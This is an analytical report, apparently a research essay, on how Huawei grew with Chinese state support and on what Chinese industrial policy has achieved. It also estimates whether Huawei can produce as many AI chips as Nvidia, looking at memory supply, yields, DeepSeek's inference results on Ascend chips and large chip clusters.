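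Huawei did not cause this collapse. In 2000 it sold $120 million of equipment outside China, and its total sales were a fifteenth of Ericsson's. Lucent's revenue fell from $30 billion to $12 billion over the next two years, mostly because operators stopped buying. Atkinson's stronger claim is that Lucent or Nortel might have recovered if Huawei had not been taking customers from them by 2004. That is plausible, but nobody can test it.

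Rubin and colleagues blame American policy, arguing that breaking up AT&T removed the foundation for long-term research and that Washington put nothing in its place. Private companies had little reason to step in. Many Silicon Valley companies give research projects two or three years, much less time than it takes to develop a new generation of mobile networks. Telecom equipment also has thin profit margins. In 2020 Huawei kept about 8 percent of its revenue as profit, Ericsson 6 and Nokia 3, while the largest American internet and software companies kept between 21 and 42 percent.

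The 2006 National Academies report warned the US government that the country would come to depend on foreign telecom equipment, and described China, and Huawei in particular, as a growing threat. The White House did not organise a response. Rubin and colleagues say that officials wanted stable relations with China and saw telecoms as ordinary commerce. Countering Huawei would also have required industrial policy, which a former National Security Council official described as "so anathematic" to many people in power. Rubin and colleagues want Washington to support technologies that matter for security but offer investors low profits and slow returns.

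The AT&T break-up is the weakest part of this account. It took effect in 1984, yet Lucent was the largest company in its industry 15 years later. Even if Rubin and colleagues are right about the break-up, American neglect explains only why no American company leads the market, not why Huawei does. Ericsson survived the crash, was far larger than Huawei and had the same chance to win Lucent's and Nortel's customers, but Huawei overtook it.

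### Others with the same backing

The best way to separate Huawei's own merits from its government's help is to compare it with other Chinese companies the government helped. In 1996 the government chose five makers of telephone switches to replace foreign suppliers, and told state bodies at every level to support them with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans. The five were Huawei, ZTE, Datang, Great Dragon and Jinpeng.

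Phenomenal World calls this "managed competition." The government limited foreign competition but let several Chinese companies compete for customers, so one company's mistakes could not ruin the whole industry. Great Dragon did not survive. Its switches had software faults, it lost a price war with domestic rivals, and many of its young engineers left for Huawei, which paid better. Some of the state's investment in Great Dragon therefore helped Huawei.

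Datang was the main developer of TD-SCDMA, the 3G standard that China promoted as its own. It had the technology and the government's support but failed commercially, according to Kang (2014) in *The Innovation Process of a Privately-Owned Enterprise and a State-Owned Enterprise*. In 2008 Datang had 12.7 percent of the Chinese 3G market, behind Huawei with 22 percent and ZTE with 29.1 percent.

ZTE is the closest comparison to Huawei. It started in Shenzhen two years before Huawei, made much the same products and, in 2008, sold more 3G equipment in China. Yet by 2020 it had about a third of Huawei's share of the world market. Kang studied the two because ownership was the main difference he could see. Huawei belongs to its employees, while ZTE's largest shareholder is a state-owned company.

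Huawei drew more on its own research than ZTE did and worked with more universities. In 2009, 13 percent of the citations in Huawei's American patent applications went to its own earlier work, compared with 6 percent for ZTE. Huawei had filed patents jointly with 29 universities, while ZTE had done so with seven. Kang also reports that 1,106 American applications by other companies cited Huawei's patents and 332 cited ZTE's. Most of that gap, which might suggest a difference in quality, comes from Huawei having filed about three times as many American applications. The rates per application were 0.35 for Huawei and 0.31 for ZTE. But a third of the applications citing ZTE came from Huawei, and without the two companies' citations of each other, the rates are 0.34 and 0.21.

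Kang takes this as evidence that private companies in China innovate better than state-owned ones, but one pair of companies can't establish that. ZTE had about half as many research staff as Huawei. Huawei also had Ren Zhengfei, and the effects of his ambition and harsh management would be hard to separate from those of ownership. The two companies had similar kinds of backing but may not have had equal amounts.

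The comparison shows that state support was not enough, but not that it was unimportant. Of the five companies Beijing chose, two became global suppliers, and ZTE, the runner-up, now sells more telecom equipment than Cisco. Two out of five is a high rate of success in an industry that was driving established companies out of business. Because all five had state support, comparing them can't show how Huawei would have done without it. Ren said in 2002 that if the government had not protected Chinese companies from foreign competition at home, "Huawei would no longer exist."

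## What Chinese industrial policy has achieved in other industries

People study Huawei because it succeeded, so its history can't show how often Chinese industrial policy works. Made in China 2025, a plan Beijing launched in 2015, offers a broader sample. It named ten sectors in which China should become a leading manufacturer, and an advisory body set more than 250 targets for them. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a study for the US Congress, China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. It succeeded in electric cars, electrical equipment, ships, medicines and space, and fell short in chips, aircraft, machine tools and farm machinery.

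Some of these targets were easy and others nearly impossible. China was already delivering 36 percent of the world's ships by tonnage when the plan began, while two analysts quoted by the commission say the chip targets rested on "highly questionable assumptions." Beijing set only vague goals for drones, yet the Chinese company DJI, which also had government money, now has almost 70 percent of the world market. Whether China met a target is therefore weak evidence of what the policy achieved.

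### Five industries

The largest programmes differ much more in their results than in their budgets.

| Industry | Aim | Main tools | Public cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars and batteries | overtake makers of petrol cars, import less oil | tax breaks and rebates for buyers, quotas for carmakers | $231 billion, 2009–2023 | Chinese brands had 62% of the world market in 2024 |
| Solar panels | 80% of the home market by 2025 | state loans, support for buyers | no overall estimate | at least 80% of every stage of world production by 2025 |
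| Shipbuilding | world's largest producer by 2015 | cheap land, steel and credit | $91 billion, 2006–2013 | 5% of world tonnage in 1999, 53% in 2024 |
| Commercial aircraft | 10% of the home market by 2025 | a state-owned manufacturer, orders from state airlines | $2.7 billion in starting assets, total unknown | 7% of home demand in 2024 |
| Chips | 50% of the home market by 2020 | state investment funds, joint ventures | $142 billion, 2014–2023 | 16.6% in 2020, about 30% in 2025 |

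The costs for cars, aircraft and chips come from *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The cost for ships comes from *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025). Most of the results come from the commission.

China's policy for cars failed at first but later succeeded. From the mid-1980s Beijing paired state-owned carmakers with foreign companies, hoping that the Chinese partners would learn to manage without foreign help, but they became dependent on foreign technology and brands. In the late 1990s private companies such as BYD and Geely entered the industry despite rules meant to keep them out. Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who became science minister, then pushed for electric cars, where foreign companies' long experience with petrol engines would matter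 less.

About 87 percent of the $231 billion supported demand, through tax exemptions, rebates and government purchases. The support fell from an average of $13,860 per car in 2018 to $4,764 in 2023. From 2015 to 2019, a car had to have a Chinese-made battery to qualify for subsidies. Beijing also let Tesla open a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, partly to push Chinese carmakers to improve. Electric cars rose from about 5 percent of Chinese car sales in 2019 to about half in 2024, 15 years after the large subsidies began. Most Chinese companies that make electric cars or their batteries still lose money.

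China's local and central governments lent money to solar panel manufacturers and supported demand, and the companies cut costs by producing on a huge scale and improving the manufacturing process. China had 47 percent of the world's solar manufacturing in 2015 and a dominant share by 2023. In shipbuilding, China overtook Japan and South Korea within a few years of making the industry a national priority in 2006.

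China has had much less success with aircraft. It built a four-engine jet in the early 1980s, abandoned it over safety worries, and then tried working with the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. In 2008 it founded the state-owned company COMAC, which delivered its first C919, a rival to the Boeing 737, in December 2022. Kennedy reports in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts* that COMAC delivered 15 C919s in 2025, against an original target of 75. Airbus and Boeing each build more than 15 planes in a month. The C919 relies on foreign suppliers for 90 percent of its components, and the Chinese engine meant for it is still in development.

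China's first industrial policy for chips dates from 1994, but its joint ventures brought little technology into the country. In 2014 Beijing turned to investing directly in chip companies through the Big Fund. (The $142 billion in the table covers all Chinese chip policy, not only this fund.) Chinese companies raised their share of world capacity for older logic chips from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. SMIC became the third-largest foundry, though with only 6 percent of foundry revenue. YMTC, a memory company founded in 2016, has come fairly close to Samsung and SK Hynix in flash memory, which stores data on phones and computers. But in late 2024 Chinese toolmakers met only 16 percent of domestic demand for chipmaking equipment, although the target had been 50 percent by 2020.

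Kennedy calls advanced chips a failure, while the commission stresses how much China has gained. They use many of the same facts, but the commission gives more weight to China's progress since 2015 and Kennedy to its distance from the leaders. That distance matters more in judging whether China could overtake them.

### How a subsidy can win a market and waste money

Suppose a ship would cost a Chinese yard 110 million yuan to build and sell for 100 million, so the yard would refuse the order. If the government pays 15 million, the yard accepts and makes a profit of 5 million. China gains an order that might otherwise have gone to a Korean yard, but the government has spent 15 million to raise profits by 5 million, because the other 10 million only covers the loss on the ship. Subsidised yards also push down world prices, and foreigners buy more than 80 percent of Chinese-built ships, so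 they get part of the benefit.

Barwick and colleagues estimated the effects of China's support for shipbuilding. They had data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014, but no record of most subsidies, because governments don't publish them. So they estimated what it cost Chinese companies to build ships, expand and enter the industry before and after the new policies. They treated any fall in costs that they couldn't otherwise explain as a subsidy, then simulated the industry with and without the support.

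A study of China's shipbuilding subsidies found that they raised the country's share of the world market from 29 to 42 percent, mostly by taking share from Japan and South Korea. It estimated that Chinese shipyards would earn about $16 billion in extra profit over their lifetimes, only 18 percent of the $91 billion in subsidies.

The type of subsidy mattered a lot. More than two-thirds of the money helped new shipyards open, for example through cheap land, and it attracted many small, inefficient ones. The number of active yards peaked in 2009 and had fallen by almost half by 2020. Investment subsidies alone would have returned 74 percent, and production subsidies alone 50 percent. Each yuan of either would also have raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan. This helps explain why they appeal to local officials, whose promotions often depend on output and revenue.

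The timing of the spending also lowered its return. The government handed out 90 percent of the money between 2006 and 2008, when shipyards were already nearly full and expansion was expensive. In the simulations, production and investment subsidies returned 38 percent during that boom and 70 percent during the slump that followed.

Beijing had trouble picking winners in shipbuilding, as it did in telecoms. After the slump began, the government stopped new companies from entering and later drew up a "White List" of yards that deserved support. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 yards on the list with the 56 that had the highest expected profits in their model. Only 31 were on both lists, and the government had favoured state-owned yards. Limiting production and investment subsidies to the yards selected using the model would have returned 71 percent, compared with 37 percent for subsidising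 all yards.

These estimates depend on the method, because if shipyards' costs fell for a reason the model missed, the researchers would have counted the saving as a subsidy. Profit may also be the wrong test of the policy, because the additional ships lowered freight rates and some of the same state-owned yards also build warships. Barwick and colleagues think the lower rates raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, though they did not work out how much of that was a gain to China.

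A government that wants the best AI for strategic reasons might likewise accept an 18 percent return. Whether subsidies make companies more capable matters more for such a government, and the evidence on that is weaker.

Li Guangwei and Lee Branstetter studied 1,657 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2011 to 2018. They counted a company as part of Made in China 2025 if its annual report mentioned the plan. A stricter version also required the company to disclose government money connected with the plan. SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, reports that these companies increased research spending as a share of sales, but showed no clear improvement in patent counts or productivity compared with similar companies. The companies in the plan were already larger and more productive before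 it began, so comparing them directly with all other companies would have overstated the plan's effect.

Branstetter and Li have good evidence that the plan did not quickly transform the companies it supported. Their evidence against subsidies in general is weaker, because the comparison companies received just as much government money in total. Their data also end three years after the plan began, before the boom in electric cars, and leave out unlisted companies such as Huawei.

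Chinese subsidies for importing capital goods, such as factory machinery, had better results. *Gains from Targeting?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) finds that they raised investment and improved several measures of company performance, especially at companies short of money. Subsidising the purchase of better machinery seems to work more reliably than subsidising entry into a favoured industry.

Estimates of China's spending on industrial policy vary widely. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a CSIS report, puts it at no less than 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019, or $248 billion. This includes subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and other support for particular companies or industries, but not general spending on education and infrastructure. By this measure, China spent more than twice as much as the United States in dollars, and more than twice as large a share of GDP as South Korea,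 which had the next-highest share among the eight economies compared.

Kennedy later changed some of the assumptions and got 4.9 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion a year, according to The Wire China. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), by three economists at the International Monetary Fund, puts the figure at about 4 percent, based on company accounts and land records. It also estimates that industrial policy lowers productivity across the Chinese economy by about 1.2 percent, by steering workers and capital to the wrong companies. That loss is substantial, but it would not force Beijing to stop.

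### Why cars and not aircraft

China's successful industries mostly used technology that was already well understood, so Chinese companies could catch up by making it more cheaply. Many companies competed in a large home market, and they could buy foreign machines or learn from foreign partners. None of these advantages was enough by itself. China buys about a fifth of the world's new airliners and bought over 30 percent of the world's chips in 2022, yet Chinese companies struggle in both industries. State-owned carmakers had foreign partners for decades and learned little from them.

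Competition helped China's electric car industry. The aircraft maker COMAC has suffered from being a bureaucratic state-owned company. It hired several hundred foreign experts but gave them little authority and kept them apart from Chinese colleagues, according to people Kennedy interviewed. But state-owned companies have sometimes done well. China required foreign train makers to share their technology in return for a part in building its high-speed railways, and its state-owned train maker, CRRC, now competes with them.

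The failures have more in common. In jet engines, advanced chips and high-end machine tools, a few foreign companies hold knowledge that took decades to build up and that they won't readily share. Even a simple product can depend on such knowledge. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country imported the tips of its ballpoint pens, mainly from Switzerland and Japan. The government spent more than $20 million on the problem, and a state-owned steelmaker announced a solution in 2017, but imports were still growing in 2023.

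Companies also learn faster when they make and sell more. Carmakers get feedback from tens of millions of vehicles a year, while the world buys only a few thousand airliners, and a serious crash could ruin a new manufacturer. Chips are a better prospect than aircraft in this respect, because foundries make them in huge numbers and can test them without risking lives.

China's AI model industry looks more like its electric car industry. Many companies compete, they can test a new version within months, and much of the underlying research is public. However, foreign carmakers hesitated for years over electric cars, while American AI companies are investing as fast as they can. Chinese carmakers could also win customers by selling good cars at lower prices. Chinese AI companies can do the same with cheap models, but winning customers this way doesn't mean they have the best model.

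The best precedent for Chinese chips may be the country's space programme. Since 2011 US law has largely barred NASA from working with China, but China has built a space station, landed a rover on Mars and completed its own satellite navigation system. State-owned organisations did most of this. Chinese rockets still cost more to launch than SpaceX's, but this matters less when the main customer is a government willing to pay almost any price to be able to launch its own. The Chinese government could also pay for expensive chips, but AI companies need millions of them.

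Kennedy expects these differences between industries to last and China to remain a follower in advanced chips. His forecast is reasonable, but he also points out that China's success in electric cars seemed entirely unlikely only five years earlier. The systematic study of Chinese industrial policy is also still in its infancy, according to Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*.

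### What Beijing is doing for AI and chips

Beijing is now using most of these policy tools at once. In 2024 it announced a third round of the Big Fund, worth $47.5 billion, to address weak points such as chipmaking tools and AI chips. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, according to Chan. Toolmakers such as NAURA and SiCarrier receive government support. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, has reportedly received money from the Big Fund and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Regulators gave another designer, Moore Threads, fast-track approval to list its shares in December 2025.

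Huawei has a larger role than the other companies. Phenomenal World reports that the government has assigned it to make China's whole chip supply chain self-sufficient. Huawei sends teams of engineers and managers to other chip companies to help solve production problems. In telecoms in the 1990s, by contrast, Beijing supported several equipment makers and let them compete. Huawei now competes with other designers of AI chips and also coordinates some of the factories and toolmakers they need.

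The government also creates demand. Local authorities hand out compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. Beijing has told companies to buy domestic chips. These made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of them. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the market. Beijing's AI Plus plan sets targets for AI use across the economy and encourages factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to adopt the technology.

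Policies that raised demand worked for electric cars because manufacturers could expand production to meet it. Chips are already scarce in China, so vouchers and requirements to buy Chinese chips mostly determine which buyers get chips and which company sells them.

Subsidies for new chip designers have a similar limit. Kennedy expects the designers to compete for a fixed amount of factory capacity. If so, another designer would add few chips to total output, much as another small shipyard added little to shipbuilding. Money for factories and tools addresses the shortage, and the third round of the Big Fund is at least directed towards them.

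### What Washington does instead

The United States also has an industrial policy for chips, because it depends on Taiwan to make the most advanced ones. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offers companies money to build factories in America. Tom's Hardware puts American spending commitments from 2014 to 2023 at $39 billion, a little over a quarter of China's $142 billion. In August 2025 the federal government in effect chose Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, as a national champion by agreeing to take a stake of about 10 percent in it. Most of the money for the stake was to come from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received.

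Public money is a small part of the American effort. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend far more, mostly on data centres. Much of that spending becomes revenue for Nvidia and TSMC, which can use it to develop their next chips. The Chinese state has to supply some of the money that American chip designers get from their customers.

Export controls are also a kind of industrial policy, since they protect American companies' lead by holding back their competitors. They hardly appear in comparisons of government spending, because Nvidia and the chip-equipment makers bear the cost in lost sales. DiPippo and colleagues leave out policies whose cost they can't estimate, so their figures understate what both governments do.

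Chan thinks controls may speed up the development of China's chip industry, and would put most of the American effort into strengthening AI at home. Kennedy wants American industrial policy to aim at new technologies that could leap past China's, not just add factories.

Export controls have also removed one of the conditions under which Chinese subsidies worked best. A company with a subsidy for foreign machinery could buy a better machine and start using it. SMIC can't buy an EUV machine at any price, so Beijing has to pay to develop a substitute before it can pay for factories that use it.

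## Whether China can make enough AI chips

China probably can't make enough AI chips to match American output before 2030. In the most detailed public estimate, a 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia this year. Since then, Huawei has moved its next chip forward, and DeepSeek has published evidence that the current one works better than rated. Both developments help Huawei, but not enough to close the gap.

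### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei can only finish as many chips as it has memory for, so Epoch AI started with the memory. It added up every supply it could identify:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | a slower and cheaper kind than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
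| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million chips. On paper, a 950 of either type is equivalent to about half an H100, and a 910C to about three-quarters. The 950s come to about 540,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs to about 330,000, for a total close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

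Nvidia produces about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. It makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has 6.6 times the computing power, equivalent to 3.9 H100s compared with 0.59 for Huawei's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

The smuggling estimate is the least certain part of the comparison. Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls it speculative. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese and American chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, so adding its Chinese competitors would raise the total by about a quarter. But Nvidia has American competitors too, including Google, which designs its own AI chips.

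### Transistor density and yield

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC could make its patterns finer with more exposures per layer, but that would slow production. Its next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, and thinks China's own EUV machines probably won't be ready until after that.

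A company with a less dense process can still make a more powerful chip by using more silicon. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and double it again with the Ascend 970 in 2028, a fourfold increase in total. If the N+4 process contributes a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from bigger dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) or more dies in each package.

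Bigger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies worked, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

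This probably explains why Huawei's dies have shrunk. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent and provide more than three times as many working dies per wafer. But a 950 has only about two-thirds of the 910C's rated computing power.

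Huawei can also sell chips with some defective parts. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes many versions of the 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. According to the study, Huawei sorts both processors and memory by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, while Nvidia sorts only its processors. This lets Huawei use silicon it would otherwise throw away, but makes some 950s slower than the headline figures suggest.

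SMIC has little spare capacity to make more AI chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry, used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate problem for China than chip design. If this is right, Epoch AI's model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that Huawei will run out of memory before processors.

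SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. The company credited AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These chips are not AI processors, though data centres need them, and SMIC can make many of them on older processes. Hsiao (2026) concluded in August, in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, that Chinese foundries could now make money on older processes but still lagged in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips.

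### Memory

HBM supply has limited Chinese AI chip production the most so far. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT, which is the country's largest memory maker, and the much smaller XMC.

CXMT is expanding quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that it was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will be starting 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents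 in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be only slightly higher than in 2026, because growing Chinese HBM production would mostly replace the stockpile.

Smuggling more HBM would increase Huawei's output, but not enough to match Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

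Huawei has also designed a chip, the 950PR, that needs less of this memory. It is built for the first stage of answering a question, when the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second stage, the model writes the answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. The 950DT, which is better at this stage, moves 4 terabytes a second between memory and processor, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR.

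Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper kind common in phones, based on its bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip. But Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, describe the memory as HBM. If Epoch AI is right, CXMT's progress in ordinary memory also helps Huawei. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory technology and two new LPDDR chips (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

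### What DeepSeek has done with Ascend

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed its users get. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on the Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

Running finished models on Ascend has gone much better. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic. Over a two-hour period reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short in large part because DeepSeek had already processed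 most of the input in earlier requests and cached the results.

DeepSeek also put its revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000. A chip earning that much around the clock would bring in revenue equal to its purchase price in about seven weeks, before electricity and other costs. DeepSeek chose which two hours to report, but the figure suggests Ascend chips can be commercially useful.

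DeepSeek also published graphs comparing the 950DT with Nvidia's B200 on the same task. A contributor read the numbers off them for 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*:

| Requests per chip at once | Ascend 950DT, tokens a second | Nvidia B200, tokens a second | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

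With only a few requests, neither chip is working near its limit, so the two look almost equal, but no one would run an expensive data centre with so few requests. The contributor guesses that DeepSeek handles about 64 requests per chip, because each user would then get close to the 138 tokens a second that DeepSeek reported.

The 950DT is rated at 18 percent of the B200's computing power and half its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expected Huawei's immature software to make its chips perform worse than their ratings suggest, but in these tests they did about twice as well as rated, relative to Nvidia's, partly because the B200 spends much of its time waiting for memory. This probably isn't true of every Ascend chip and every task, since the 950PR has much less bandwidth and few companies can tune software as well as DeepSeek. If it were, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be 13-fold instead of 26-fold.

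The evidence on training is weaker. Huawei says developers have trained more than 40 models on Ascend (黄, 2026, *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*), but that count doesn't measure the models' size or quality. *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (ABC News, 2026) cites analysts who say model training in China still often relies on American chips. Shan and Patel are more optimistic about the software than Epoch AI, and think DeepSeek will probably be using mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. That seems plausible for running models, but DeepSeek still has to show that it can train them on Huawei's chips, which it failed to do with R2.

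### Why memory matters less by 2028

Nvidia's lead in compute can be split into two factors, how much more memory it has and how much more computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates both for a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
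| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The total for 2026 is far above 26 because it counts only the 240,000 chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. By 2028 CXMT should be making much more HBM and wasting less of it, which shrinks the first factor, but the second grows because Nvidia will have moved mainly to the much more powerful Rubin Ultra. An extra gigabyte of memory would then add only a ninth as much compute at Huawei as at Nvidia. Huawei could put more processing power beside each gigabyte, but that would take more of SMIC's wafers.

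This forecast depends on the Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished. Reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. More memory per chip would reduce Nvidia's lead per gigabyte, but it would also reduce the number of chips Nvidia could make.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. Measured by bandwidth, its output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Bandwidth matters more than computing power for generating long answers, but less for training.

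The 2028 estimate also leaves out chips that don't use HBM, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign of more such chips in Huawei's roadmap, but Huawei has since announced the 960PR for 2027. If the 960PR uses cheaper memory instead of HBM, the estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents is too low. Even 2 million of these chips, each worth about one H100, would bring Huawei to only about 3 percent of Nvidia's output.

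### A generous case for 2030

Epoch AI also tried assumptions that favour China, in which Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and well above the estimates Epoch AI cites for China's total memory capacity. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Nvidia would still make about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030.

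This calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with eight times the computing power of a 950 and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei hasn't published those specifications, and Epoch AI calls the result one scenario, not a forecast. Each chip would have the computing power of about four H100s, so Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. If nearly all of the improvement came from adding silicon, each 980 would need almost seven times as much silicon as a 950. SMIC might well run short of capacity before CXMT does.

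### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips mainly by building systems far larger than the 384-chip CloudMatrix. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* reports that the company plans its systems around the process nodes "practically" available to mainland China. In 2025, Huawei planned for the Atlas 950 to connect 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 to connect 15,488, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

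These numbers aren't directly comparable. In Nvidia's current rack, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei can't do that for thousands of chips. It puts 64 in a rack, combines 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups through another layer of switches. Data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but Epoch AI notes that the company doesn't publish the figures needed to tell how fast the data gets across.

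This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. With the experts spread over more chips, each chip has less to read from memory. 钛媒体 reports that in DeepSeek's tests, spreading them over 64 chips gave better throughput than using eight. But DeepSeek warns that once memory bandwidth stops being the limit, the extra communication from spreading them further outweighs the benefit. The tests therefore support linking dozens of chips but provide little evidence about linking thousands.

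Huawei's evidence for training comes from a simulation, in which a cluster of 100,000 chips would use its computing power 2.75 times as well if built from 4,000-chip systems instead of eight-chip servers. 黄 also reports Huawei's claim that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in ordinary clusters. Eliminating communication delays that take up 40 percent of training time would make training only 1.67 times as fast. To get a gain of 2.75 times this way, the delays would have to take up at least 64 percent of the time, which suggests that Huawei picked an unusually bad case for comparison.

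But customers are buying the systems. Huawei (2025) said it had shipped more than 300 of its 910C systems by September 2025. A year later, it said customers had deployed more than 1,000 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). At 384 chips each, that would be about 384,000 chips, which is plausible if Huawei had made roughly 600,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates.

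The biggest systems are still mostly plans. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the planned maximum, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026). Huawei has also announced a cluster of more than a million Ascend chips. Building one in 2026 would take at least two-thirds of the year's production.

### Stacking processors

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits so that the same area can hold up to twice as many transistors without making either layer denser. Stacking also shortens the distance signals travel. Huawei hopes to use LogicFolding to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, though Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power and cost more than a true 1.4-nanometre one.

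The first test is a phone processor, Huawei's folded 2026 Kirin chip. Huawei reports that it has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41 percent less power and runs up to 13 percent faster. Users can't get the last two gains at once, because the power saving applies when the chip runs more slowly at a lower voltage.

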